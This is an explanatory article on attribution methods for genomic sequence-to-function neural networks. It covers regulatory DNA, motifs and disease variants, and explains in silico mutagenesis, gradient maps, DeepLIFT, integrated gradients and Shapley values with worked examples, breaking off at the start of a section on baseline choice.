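# Attribution methods for genomic sequence models: finding regulatory motifs and interpreting disease variants

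## DNA, binding motifs and the models that read them

Attribution methods for genomic sequence models are techniques for finding which letters in a stretch of DNA led a neural network to its prediction. These networks, called sequence-to-function models, take DNA sequence as input and predict the result of a laboratory measurement, such as how much of a certain protein is bound to that DNA in liver cells. Geneticists want an explanation as well as a prediction because most inherited variants linked to common diseases lie in DNA that doesn't code for protein, where it is hard to tell from the sequence alone what a change does.

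### How cells control their genes

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion DNA letters (A, C, G and T). Only about 1.5% of it codes for proteins, according to *Functional Annotation of GWAS Loci Using Public Transcriptome and Epigenome Datasets* (2026). *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions* (2025) cites an estimate that the functional part of the rest may be four to five times as large as the coding part. Much of this functional noncoding DNA controls when and where genes are active. A neuron and a liver cell carry nearly the same DNA but use different genes, largely because they contain different transcription factors. These are proteins that bind short DNA patterns and raise or lower gene activity. Biologists usually measure a gene's activity, or expression, by counting the RNA copies that cells make of it.

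Transcription factors act largely in regulatory elements, stretches of 100 to 1,000 letters that hold binding sites for several factors at once (Zeitlinger, Roy and colleagues, 2025, *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics*). A promoter surrounds the point where the copying of a gene starts, and tends to be accessible in every cell type. An enhancer activates promoters from a distance, often in only a few cell types. That distance can exceed a million letters, and an enhancer can skip the nearest gene to act on another one (Foutadakis, Bourika and colleagues, 2025, *Machine learning tools for deciphering the regulatory logic of enhancers*). A variant's position on the chromosome is therefore not enough to tell which gene it affects. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) increases the catalogue of human candidates from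 0.9 million elements to 2.37 million. They are called candidates because biochemical marks identify them but do not prove that they have a function.

Those marks and the training data for the neural networks come from a few kinds of experiment. In ChIP-seq, researchers pull a chosen protein out of cells along with the DNA attached to it, then sequence that DNA. Places where the fragments pile up, called peaks, are where the protein was bound. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq use enzymes that cut or tag DNA mainly where its packaging proteins leave it exposed, so the density of cuts measures accessibility. A reporter assay puts a piece of DNA next to a test gene and measures how much the gene's output changes. A massively parallel version (MPRA) does this for thousands of pieces at once, though usually outside the chromosome, away from the DNA's native surroundings.

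### Motifs, matrices and logos

A transcription factor can bind a range of similar sequences. Its motif is the short pattern they share, usually 6 to 20 letters long, with some positions nearly fixed and others more variable. A position weight matrix is the standard way to write down a motif. Suppose an experiment has found sixteen four-letter binding sites for an imaginary factor. For each position, the table gives the number of sites with each letter and, in brackets, the letter's weight.

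| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (−2.00) | 13 (1.70) | 2 (−1.00) | 7 (0.81) |
| C | 1 (−2.00) | 1 (−2.00) | 4 (0.00) | 1 (−2.00) |
| G | 13 (1.70) | 1 (−2.00) | 2 (−1.00) | 7 (0.81) |
| T | 1 (−2.00) | 1 (−2.00) | 8 (1.00) | 1 (−2.00) |
| Information (bits) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The weight is log2(p / 0.25), where p is the fraction of sites with that letter at that position and 0.25 is the fraction expected if all four letters were equally common. In practice, one adds a small number to every count, because a letter that never occurred would otherwise get a weight of minus infinity. A sequence's score is the sum of its letters' weights, so GATA scores 1.70 + 1.70 + 1.00 + 0.81 = 5.21. Replacing the first A with C lowers the score to 1.51, but replacing the last A with G leaves it unchanged.

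The bottom row of the table gives the information at each position, which measures how strongly the factor prefers some letters over others. It is the average of the four letters' weights, with each letter counted in proportion to its share p. It ranges from 0 bits, where all four letters are equally common, to 2 bits, where only one occurs. A sequence logo shows these numbers by stacking the four letters at each position. The height of the stack equals the information, and each letter takes up its share p of that height. At position 1 of the example, the logo would show a tall G above three very short letters.

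Biologists now have matrices for most human transcription factors. A 2018 survey counted about 1,600 of these factors and found no established motif for more than a quarter of them. Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, tested 332 of the poorly known ones and obtained motifs for 177. Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025), in *JASPAR 2026*, present a release of the long-running public collection JASPAR that holds 1,019 vertebrate profiles. They also name the two main weaknesses of the matrix format. Adding up weights assumes that each position contributes to binding independently, and the matrix contains no information about the surrounding DNA.

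### Why most matches are not bound

Scanning the genome with a matrix and marking every place that scores above a cut-off gives far too many sites. Many of these matches are expected by chance. In random DNA, an exact eight-letter pattern occurs on average once every 4^8 = 65,536 starting points. The two strands of the human genome have about six billion starting points, so the pattern would match about 92,000 times. If four of the eight positions each accept either of two letters, the number rises sixteenfold, to about 1.5 million. Real scans give similar numbers. *GHT-SELEX demonstrates unexpectedly high intrinsic sequence specificity and complex DNA binding* (Jolma, Hernandez-Corchado and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical scan with default settings returns more than a million potential sites, very few of which the factor occupies in cells.

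Biologists disagree about the reason. Packaging hides many sites, and factors often need a partner bound next to them. The matrices themselves might also be poor, and the GHT-SELEX experiments give some support to that explanation. Researchers exposed purified factors to small fragments of naked human DNA, sequenced the fragments that stuck, and compared the sites with ChIP-seq peaks from living cells for 137 factors. They measured agreement as the number of shared sites divided by the number of sites in either set. The median was 0.127, compared with 0.0025 when they deliberately mismatched the factors and 0.56 between repeats of the same ChIP-seq experiment. For CTCF, a factor that organises the folding of the genome, agreement reached 0.45. Carefully chosen matrices did about as well as the naked-DNA experiment, so the motif alone carries more information about binding in cells than most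 biologists had assumed.

The figure of 0.127 is a best case, because the team set the cut-offs separately for each factor to make the overlap as large as possible. Zinc-finger proteins, many of which have long and distinctive motifs, also dominate the collection and raise the overall figure. Their median was 0.18, compared with 0.06 for all other factors. Many of the well-studied factors that regulate development showed little overlap.

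DNA packaging is only part of the problem. In plants, *Genome-wide modelling of plant transcription factor binding captures regulatory variants* (2026) compares motif-based predictions with DAP-seq, which measures binding to extracted DNA in the test tube. Calling a site bound wherever the motif occurred gave an average false discovery rate of 0.819, so about four in five calls were wrong even on extracted DNA. A neural network that also used the surrounding sequence lowered the rate by 0.314, so that sequence contains some of the information a matrix lacks.

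### From matrices to neural networks

One-hot encoding converts a DNA sequence into numbers that a network can process. A sequence of L letters becomes a table with L rows, one per position, and 4 columns, one per letter. Each row has a 1 in the column of the letter present and 0 elsewhere. With the columns in the order A, C, G, T, the sequence GATA becomes (0,0,1,0), (1,0,0,0), (0,0,0,1), (1,0,0,0). Scoring a sequence with a position weight matrix means multiplying the one-hot table by the weights entry by entry and summing the products.

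The first layer of a convolutional network does the same thing with many small weight tables, called filters, which it slides along the sequence. The filters' weights come from training rather than from counts of binding sites. Training adjusts all the weights in the network until its predictions come close to the measurements. Later layers combine the filters' outputs and can therefore represent spacing, partners and context. *Basset* (2016), which introduced a network for predicting accessibility, found that its 300 filters had recovered many known motifs. But *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that first-layer filters settle into stable motifs only when the network's design encourages it. Inspecting filters is thus an unreliable way to find out what a network has learned, and it could not explain the prediction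 for a particular sequence in any case.

Models differ in what they predict. The older ones classify sequences. As described in *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations* (2026), DeepBind gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether a given protein binds a sequence, and DeepSEA gives one for whether there is a peak in each of 2,002 experiments. Other models predict a count, such as the activity of a sequence in a reporter assay, or a profile, which is the signal at every letter or in small bins. ChromBPNet, a widely used model of accessibility, predicts both. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026), it takes in 2,114 letters and predicts the total number of sequencing reads over the central 1,000 and their distribution letter by letter. Across 189 cell types, the median correlation between predicted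 and measured log counts was 0.78 in peaks on chromosomes kept out of training. Enformer and Borzoi cover 200,000 to 500,000 letters and, like Google DeepMind's later AlphaGenome, predict the results of many kinds of experiment at once.

DNA language models are also neural networks that take DNA as input, but they train on sequence alone, without experimental measurements, typically by predicting hidden or following letters. The same approach has worked well for proteins but less well so far for regulatory DNA. A plausible reason, offered by Nagai and colleagues, is that evolution preserves a regulatory element's function more than its exact letters, so the few letters that matter are hard to pick out from the background, which the model has to predict just as carefully. These models also don't account for cell type, although the same enhancer may be active in one tissue and inactive in another.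 For these reasons, sequence-to-function models remain the usual choice for regulatory DNA, and most attribution work concerns them.

### Variants linked to disease

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people who differ in a trait, such as height or whether they have a disease, and tests at each variable position whether one letter is associated with the trait. The letter in the standard human genome is called the reference allele, and a different letter at that position is the alternative allele. In *Systematic Localization of Common Disease-Associated Variation in Regulatory DNA*, Maurano, Humbert and colleagues (2012) found that about 93% of the variants identified by such studies by 2012 lay outside coding sequence. They mapped accessible DNA in 349 cell and tissue samples and checked whether 5,134 of the non-coding variants lay in it. Of these, 57.1% lay in DNA that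 was accessible in at least one sample, and another 19.5% always occurred together with a variant that did.

The sum, 76.6%, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the accessible sites of all the samples together covered 42.2% of the genome. The enrichment over other common variants was 40%. Still, the share inside accessible DNA rose to 69.8% among associations that an independent study had confirmed, which is hard to attribute to chance.

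Non-coding variants dominate the results of association studies partly because there is more non-coding DNA. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) add an argument from natural selection in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*. A large association study ranks variants by 2α²p(1−p), where α is the variant's effect on the trait and p is its frequency, so a harmful variant that selection keeps rare ranks low even if its effect is large. Damage to a protein tends to do harm wherever the body uses that protein. A regulatory variant can change a gene's activity in one cell type or at one stage of development without affecting others, so it has a better chance of becoming common enough to detect.

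An association still does not identify the variant responsible, because people inherit DNA in long blocks and neighbouring variants tend to occur together. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium and measure it as r². When r² is 1, two variants are perfectly correlated and association data cannot separate them. A signal therefore usually covers a block of correlated variants, and statistical fine-mapping has to narrow it down, as *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* (2026) explains.

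Expression data help somewhat. An expression quantitative trait locus (eQTL) is a variant whose alleles are associated with higher or lower expression of a gene across people. But eQTLs have overlapped only partly with the hits from association studies, as Zeitlinger and colleagues note. Linkage disequilibrium also makes it hard to tell which variant is causal, as it does in association studies.

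Sequence models can get around the correlation between variants in a block by scoring each variant separately. The variant effect score is the model's prediction for the alternative allele minus its prediction for the reference allele. In the codebook project, Jolma and colleagues examined 2,260 cases in which a factor bound one allele more than the other and the variant strongly changed the motif match. Even plain matrices predicted the favoured allele in 74% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

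### Importance maps and three questions about them

A variant effect score is a single number that doesn't show why the prediction changed. The variant may have broken a binding site, created one, or altered a pattern that the model uses but that has no counterpart in biology. To find out, researchers compute an importance map, which scores how much the letter at each position in the sequence contributed to the prediction. They often draw the map like a sequence logo, with each letter of the actual sequence scaled by its score.

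For a position weight matrix, the attribution map can be read directly from the matrix. In GATA the G contributes 1.70 and the T contributes 1.00, and the contributions add up to the total score. A neural network has no such table, because the same G may contribute a lot beside one neighbour and nothing beside another. Attribution methods offer different ways to assign the scores anyway. In silico mutagenesis, for example, changes each letter in turn and records how the prediction changes. These methods generally explain one number at a time, so a user with a profile model must first reduce the profile to a single value, and Nagai and colleagues warn that the choice of reduction can change the map considerably.

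People ask three different things of such a map, and a good answer to one does not carry over to the others.

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects the model. If the map gives a letter a high score, changing that letter, alone or with others, should change the prediction. One can check this entirely by computer.

An attribution map can faithfully reflect a model and still be wrong about biology, because the model itself may be wrong. For example, Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq, inserts more often at certain sequences, and a network trained on uncorrected data can learn that preference. A faithful map would then highlight letters that affect where Tn5 inserts but have no function in the cell. A map may also mislead because the model handles altered sequences badly, even when the attribution method is not at fault. Judging biological validity takes laboratory measurements, preferably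 of the effects of changing the highlighted letters.

An attribution map can faithfully explain a model and correctly identify a binding site without helping a clinician decide about a patient. Suppose a map correctly shows that a child's variant destroys a binding site in an enhancer active in the heart. Another enhancer may make up for the loss, or the gene may have nothing to do with the child's illness. The clinician needs to know whether the variant explains the disease and whether knowing this would change the diagnosis or the care.

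## 2015 to 2016: changing one letter at a time, and gradients

The first deep networks for regulatory DNA came with ways to explain their predictions. In 2015 the developers of DeepBind drew what they called a mutation map, which plots how changes in a protein's target sequence affect the binding score, according to the news site The Transmitter. DeepSEA followed the same year, and its original version predicted 919 laboratory measurements at once. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for the detection and prioritization of genomic mutations* (2023) explains that DeepSEA scores a variant from the 1,000 letters centred on it. DeepSEA's developers scored every possible single-letter change in a sequence the same way to find the letters that mattered most to a particular prediction.

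*Basset* went furthest in interpreting the maps biologically. Its network takes in 600 letters and predicts the probability that the sequence is accessible in each of 164 cell types. The paper changed every letter to each alternative and gave each position two scores. The loss score is the largest drop in predicted accessibility from any of the three changes, and the gain score is the largest rise. The paper interpreted a high loss score as the mark of a working motif that a mutation could damage, and a high gain score as a sign that one change might create a binding site.

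Their main example is a region of chromosome 9 that is accessible in embryonic stem cells. The loss scores there highlighted the pattern TGASTCA (S stands for C or G), the motif of the AP-1 protein complex. ChIP-seq experiments had found two of the complex's proteins bound there, and the motif has changed little in evolution.

They also tried the network on disease variants, including rs4409785, which is associated with the skin condition vitiligo and with rheumatoid arthritis. Statistical fine-mapping gave it an 85.3% probability of being the causal variant for vitiligo. The network predicted a 0.8% chance that the region is accessible in embryonic stem cells with the common letter T, and a 73.24% chance with C, which creates a binding site for CTCF. The team then checked CTCF binding data from 88 cell types. Eleven had a significant peak at the variant, and all eleven carried the C allele.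 This is good evidence about binding but much weaker evidence about vitiligo, because the gene that researchers suspect lies 6.28 million letters away.

Genome-wide evidence for Basset's scores is weak. The team compared them with PhyloP, a measure of how well evolution has conserved each position. They fitted a regression to predict PhyloP from all 328 scores per position (loss and gain in 164 cell types) and tested it on held-out positions. The correlation with conservation was 0.188 for the loss scores alone and 0.221 for both kinds together, so the scores explained less than 5% of the variation. Conservation is only a rough test, because evolution preserves letters for many reasons besides accessibility. The result is consistent with the team's reading of the maps but does little to confirm it letter by letter.

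### In silico mutagenesis step by step

All three groups used in silico mutagenesis (ISM). One first runs the model on the original sequence s and stores the prediction f(s). Then, at each position l, one replaces the letter present, r, with each of the other three letters in turn, leaves the rest of the sequence alone, and runs the model again. The score for putting letter b at position l is

ISM(l, b) = f(s with b at l) − f(s).

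We can try this on a small model, the position weight matrix from the previous section, which gave GATA a score of 5.21. The first four rows of this table show how each substitution changes that score, and each of the last three reduces the changes at each position to a single number.

| | G (position 1) | A (position 2) | T (position 3) | A (position 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to A | −3.70 | – | −2.00 | – |
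| Change to C | −3.70 | −3.70 | −1.00 | −2.81 |
| Change to G | – | −3.70 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| Change to T | −3.70 | −3.70 | – | −2.81 |
| Largest drop | 3.70 | 3.70 | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| Mean drop | 3.70 | 3.70 | 1.67 | 1.87 |
| Centred value | 2.78 | 2.78 | 1.25 | 1.40 |

Basset uses the largest drop as its loss score. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, define importance similarly, as the largest change that any of the three substitutions causes. The centred value is the letter's own ISM score, which is zero, minus the average over all four letters. It always equals three quarters of the mean drop, so plots of the two have the same shape and differ only in scale.

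The choice between maximum and mean matters more. Position 4 looks 40% more important than position 3 by the largest drop, but only 12% more important by the mean, because one of the three substitutions at position 4 doesn't lower the prediction. *Global importance analysis* (2021) uses a third summary, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. This loses the sign, so a letter that lowers the prediction looks the same as one that raises it.

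Groups also differ in how they measure a change. DeepSEA uses a log2 fold change, according to *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction* (2024). On that scale, a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as about 1. The plain difference is 0.01, which would hardly show on a map. Two ISM maps can therefore look different even when the sequence and model are the same.

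### The cost, and ways to reduce it

For a sequence of L letters, ISM needs 3L predictions in addition to the original one, so a 1,000-letter sequence needs 3,000. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that accepts up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 letters. A complete map of a sequence that long would take 3,145,728 extra predictions, or about 36 days at one second each. In practice, users of such models mutate a short window and leave the rest of the sequence fixed.

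Longer sequences also make each prediction slower. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, timed ISM on ten sequences at several lengths. All ten together took 22 seconds at 1,000 letters and 6,127 seconds at 20,000 letters, which is 273 times as long for 20 times the length.

Much of this work is redundant in a convolutional network, because each filter covers only a few letters. In a plain stack of convolutions, the number of letters that can affect one output position (the receptive field) is 1 plus the sum of (k − 1) over the layers, where k is a layer's filter width. Three layers of width 7 give 1 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 19 letters. Changing one letter can alter at most 19 positions in the third layer's output, but ordinary ISM also recomputes all the positions that stay the same.

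A program named fastISM recomputes only the affected positions. It needs large batches of sequences to pay off, though, and with small ones it is usually slower than ordinary ISM, according to Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating in-silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing*. Their own method, Yuzu, works on the same principle as pooled medical testing. If nearly all samples are negative, a laboratory can mix them into a smaller number of pools and work out the individual results from the pools. Yuzu does this with mutated sequences:

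1. It takes the difference between each mutant and the original, which is zero almost everywhere.
2. It mixes these differences, with random weights, into a small number of combined inputs and runs the convolution on those.
3. It solves a set of linear equations to recover what each mutant would have produced.

The recovery is exact because convolution is linear. For a nonlinear step, Yuzu adds the original values back, applies the step and subtracts again.

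The number of combined inputs depends on the receptive field, not the sequence length. Schreiber and colleagues report speedups of more than tenfold on several common designs. Sasse and colleagues measured a tenfold speedup on a network with three convolutional layers but only a fivefold speedup on one with eight, and their graphics processor couldn't run Yuzu on sequences longer than 2,000 letters. Once every position can affect every output, Yuzu has to use ordinary computation, so it is unlikely to help much with the long-range models for which ISM requires the most computation.

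ISM has practical advantages that partly make up for the computation it requires. It uses only a model's predictions, so it works on any kind of model. The same mutated sequences can also be used for every output, which is convenient when a network makes predictions for 164 cell types at once.

### Gradient maps

A gradient measures how fast the prediction would change if one entry of the one-hot table rose slightly. It is g(l, b) = ∂f/∂x(l, b), where x(l, b) is the entry for letter b at position l. The derivative exists because the network accepts any numbers as input, even though the entries for real DNA are always 0 or 1. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all 4L of them in one backward pass through the network. A map of these values is called a saliency map, a term from image recognition.

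Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the one-hot table, which keeps only the value for the letter present at each position. In *Deep Motif Dashboard*, Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016) applied it to networks that classify binding sites. They took absolute values, so their maps show how strongly a letter influences the prediction but not in which direction. To extract a motif, they cut out the nine-letter stretch with the highest total.

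Greenside and colleagues keep the signs. For classifiers, they also take the gradient of the number that the network converts to a probability. The conversion flattens out near 0 and 1, so gradients of the probability itself would be tiny for the most confident predictions.

For a position weight matrix, the gradient is the table of weights, so gradient times input gives each letter of GATA its own weight. The T at position 3 (1.00) ranks above the A at position 4 (0.81), although every ISM summary in the table above ranks the A higher. They differ because gradient times input ignores the other letters possible at each position. The A's own weight is modest, but replacing it with C or T would lower the sequence's score a lot.

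### Approximating ISM from the gradient

The gradient contains values for the absent letters too, and with these one can approximate ISM. A first-order Taylor approximation treats the model as a straight line near the original sequence. For a changed sequence s′,

f(s′) ≈ f(s) + Σ g(l, b) · [s′(l, b) − s(l, b)],

where the sum runs over all positions and letters. Replacing r with b at one position lowers one entry of the table from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. Everything else stays the same, so all but two terms of the sum vanish:

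f(s′) − f(s) ≈ g(l, b) − g(l, r).

The effect of the change is roughly the gradient at the new letter minus the gradient at the old one. For the T at position 3 of GATA, changing to C gives 0.00 − 1.00 = −1.00. This matches the ISM value exactly because the matrix is linear. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) contains the same formula for a model of RNA. Sasse and colleagues also show that centring these approximate scores is the same as subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position. Another group had derived this correction from geometry to reduce noise in gradient maps.

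How accurate the approximation is depends on how close the model is to linear. Sasse and colleagues trained a network to predict accessibility in 81 types of mouse immune cell, then compared approximate and full ISM on 9,158 regions from a chromosome they had kept out of training. The average correlation was 0.7, and 87% of the maps reached at least 0.6. The approximation was consistently closer to full ISM than the raw gradient was. It was also much faster than full ISM, taking 0.75 seconds for the ten sequences of 20,000 letters.

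They defend the approximation by pointing out that full ISM maps from two training runs of the same network, differing only in their random starting values, correlated at 0.58 on average. By that standard, the approximation error is smaller than the uncertainty that training introduces. But this is a weak standard for explaining one particular model, because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in the ISM scores unaccounted for. Some motif-like stretches also appeared only in the approximate maps.

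More troubling, the match was worse for models that predicted better. The correlation peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the training data and had dropped to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted best. Networks trained on a small part of the data also matched better but predicted worse. Sasse and colleagues suspect that a network first learns simple additive effects and only later learns how letters interact, which a straight line can't represent. If so, a large gap between the two maps might be a useful sign that a sequence contains strong interactions. The correlation also depended on the network's design, falling to 0.61 in a version built on ReLU, a step that sets negative values to zero and is used in Basset and many other genomic networks.

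### Two copies of a motif

A more basic problem affects full ISM as well as the gradient. Suppose a regulatory element can hold two copies of a motif, and one copy is enough for full activity. A toy model of this is

y = min(1, a + b),

where a is 1 if the first copy is present and 0 if not, and b does the same for the second. With both copies in place, y = min(1, 2) = 1. If a mutation destroys the first copy, y = min(1, 1) = 1, so ISM gives that copy a score of zero. By symmetry the second copy gets zero too. The gradient does no better. When a + b is 2, a small change in either leaves y at 1, so both derivatives are zero, and so are gradient times input and the Taylor approximation. Yet destroying both copies takes y from 1 to 0.

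This is the saturation problem. The output has reached a ceiling, and no single change lowers it. ISM would give a single copy a score of 1, but adding a second copy drops the first copy's score to 0. Greenside and colleagues give repeated motifs that buffer each other as a typical example in DNA. Sasse and colleagues compare the problem to knocking out a gene whose close relative takes over its function.

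Zero is the correct score if the question is how the prediction changes when one letter changes and nothing else does, which is what ISM measures. That score is useful to someone who wants to know whether a variant in one of the two copies matters, because it means the other copy compensates, provided the model is right. But the model may be wrong. If a classifier already assigns a probability near 1 to a protein binding, a real weakening of the binding may barely change its output.

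ISM does not divide a prediction among the letters behind it. In the toy model, the prediction is 1 but the scores add up to 0. The sum can also be too large. If the element needs both copies, so that y = a × b, destroying either one takes y from 1 to 0, so each copy scores 1 and the scores add up to 2.

Mutating letters in pairs would reveal the two redundant copies, but a sequence of 1,000 letters has about 4.5 million possible double changes, and this approach would miss all three copies if there were a third. Dividing the credit among the copies requires comparing the sequence with one that has none of them. DeepLIFT, the best-known early answer to saturation, does this with a neutral baseline sequence.

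## 2016 to 2019: scores measured against a baseline sequence

In silico mutagenesis shows how a prediction would change if one letter changed. From 2016, a second group of methods compared the prediction for a sequence with the prediction for a neutral baseline sequence and divided the difference among the letters. If a model predicts 9 for an enhancer and 2 for the baseline, the letters' scores must add up to 7. A letter can receive a share even if changing it alone would not affect the prediction, which is how these methods handle the two redundant motif copies described in the previous section.

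### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT first appeared in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, gave the fuller version described here. One runs the network on the sequence and on the baseline, and records the value of every internal unit both times. Write Δx for the difference in a unit x between the two runs, and Δt for the difference in the output. DeepLIFT gives each input x_i a contribution C_i such that

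Σ C_i = Δt.

The paper calls this requirement summation-to-delta. To carry the contributions through many layers, it defines a multiplier, m = C / Δx, the contribution per unit of difference. A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it describes the whole step from the baseline to the input instead of a tiny step at the input. Multipliers also combine like gradients. To get from an input x to an output z through a layer of units y_j, one multiplies along each route and adds the routes up:

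m(x, z) = Σ m(x, y_j) · m(y_j, z).

One backward pass therefore scores every letter.

In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear step with a single input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy / Δx, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. The two-copy model y = min(1, a + b) illustrates this rule. A network can compute it in three steps: z = 1 − a − b, h = max(0, z), and y = 1 − h.

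| | a | b | z | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both copies present | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The gradient of h is zero when z is −1, so a gradient map gives both copies a score of zero. The Rescale multiplier from z to h is −1 / −2 = 0.5. The multipliers from a to z and from h to y are both −1, so the multiplier from a to y is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each copy scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the difference of 1 in y.

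The rule also avoids an error that gradient times input makes near thresholds. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its input passes 10, then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the input and -10 to the threshold, which is not part of any letter's score. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to the input. In DNA models, gradient times input can inflate scores in the same way when a filter barely responds to a weak motif match.

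The Rescale rule can miss an important input when positive and negative inputs cancel. Suppose an element's activity equals the strength of the weaker of its two motifs, o = min(x1, x2), where x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and both are 0 in the baseline. A network can compute this as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2). The ReLU's input is −2 and its output is 0, the same as in the baseline, so its multiplier is 0 and x1 gets all the credit. The stronger motif, x2, gets none, although the activity would be zero without it.

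The RevealCancel rule separates the positive part of the ReLU's input (+1, from x1) from the negative part (−3, from x2). For each part, it averages the effects of adding that part first and adding it second. The positive part raises the output by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second, so its average effect is 0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for the negative part. Propagating these values back to the inputs gives each motif a score of 0.5.

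Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated 200-letter sequences containing up to three planted copies each of the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs. A network learned to detect each motif and the presence of both. For the last task, gradient times input, integrated gradients (described below) and the Rescale rule occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less, even when both motifs were present. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Using it in the convolutional layers too made the maps noisier, probably because it assigned importance to filters that had not activated. The correct answer is known in this test, but motifs planted in random letters are much easier to interpret than an enhancer.

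Most current software lacks RevealCancel. The *DeepLIFT* documentation from Kundaje's laboratory explains that DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum support more kinds of network but only the Rescale rule. A recent paper that reports "DeepLIFT" scores has therefore most likely used Rescale, which has the weakness just described.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, started from a list of requirements, because they had found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a bad model. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

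IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα.

Here F is the model, i is one entry of the one-hot table, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the two-copy model, both copies equal α along this line. The gradient for each copy is 1 over the first half of the line, where a + b is below 1, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so each copy again scores 0.5.

In practice, users replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, then check that the scores add up to the difference in output. The intermediate points are a weakness for DNA because they don't correspond to real sequences. If the baseline has an A where the actual sequence has a G, the halfway point is half A and half G. The network never saw such an input in training, so its gradients there may have little to do with real DNA.

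The paper's main requirements, which it calls axioms, are these:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one entry and the predictions differ, that entry gets a non-zero score. An entry that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
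- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This is the same as summation-to-delta.
- Symmetry: two entries that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores.

Gradients fail the first axiom, as the two-copy model shows. DeepLIFT fails the second. The paper's example uses two networks,

f = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2)) and g = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2)),

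which always give the same output. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, with a baseline of zeros, that output is 1. The Rescale rule divides it into 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but into 2 and −1 for g. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

It is less clear how often this matters in real networks. Independent researchers quoted in the DeepLIFT documentation found a very high correlation between Rescale scores and integrated gradients, as did DeepLIFT's developers.

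### Shapley values, and averaging over baselines

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For a DNA sequence, one starts with the baseline and switches positions to their actual letters one at a time, crediting each with the change in prediction that it causes. The credit depends on the order, so one averages over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

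The sum runs over every set S of positions that does not include i, n is the number of positions, and f(S) is the prediction when the positions in S have their actual letters and the rest have baseline letters. In the two-copy model, whichever copy comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each copy averages 0.5 over the two orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT, explain a prediction as a starting value plus one contribution per feature. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the starting value and contributions add up to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every context. They named these scores SHAP values.

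Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for DNA, since a sequence of 1,000 positions has 2^1000 subsets, about 10^301. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) proposed DeepLIFT as a fast approximation that assumes the inputs are independent and the network is linear. One-hot DNA violates the first assumption, because a 1 for one letter forces a 0 for the other three, and any useful deep network violates the second. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore describes DeepLIFT's results as biased estimates. RevealCancel comes closer to the exact values because, according to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), it computes exact Shapley values for the positive and negative parts at each step and approximates only when it passes them on.

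DeepLIFT/SHAP, the version in common use, computes DeepLIFT scores against each of K baseline sequences and averages them. The averaged scores add up to f(s) minus the average prediction for the baselines. With 20 baselines, this takes 20 backward passes for one output. Integrated gradients with 50 steps per baseline would take 1,000, and ISM on a 2,114-letter sequence takes 6,342 extra predictions.

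### Choosing the baseline

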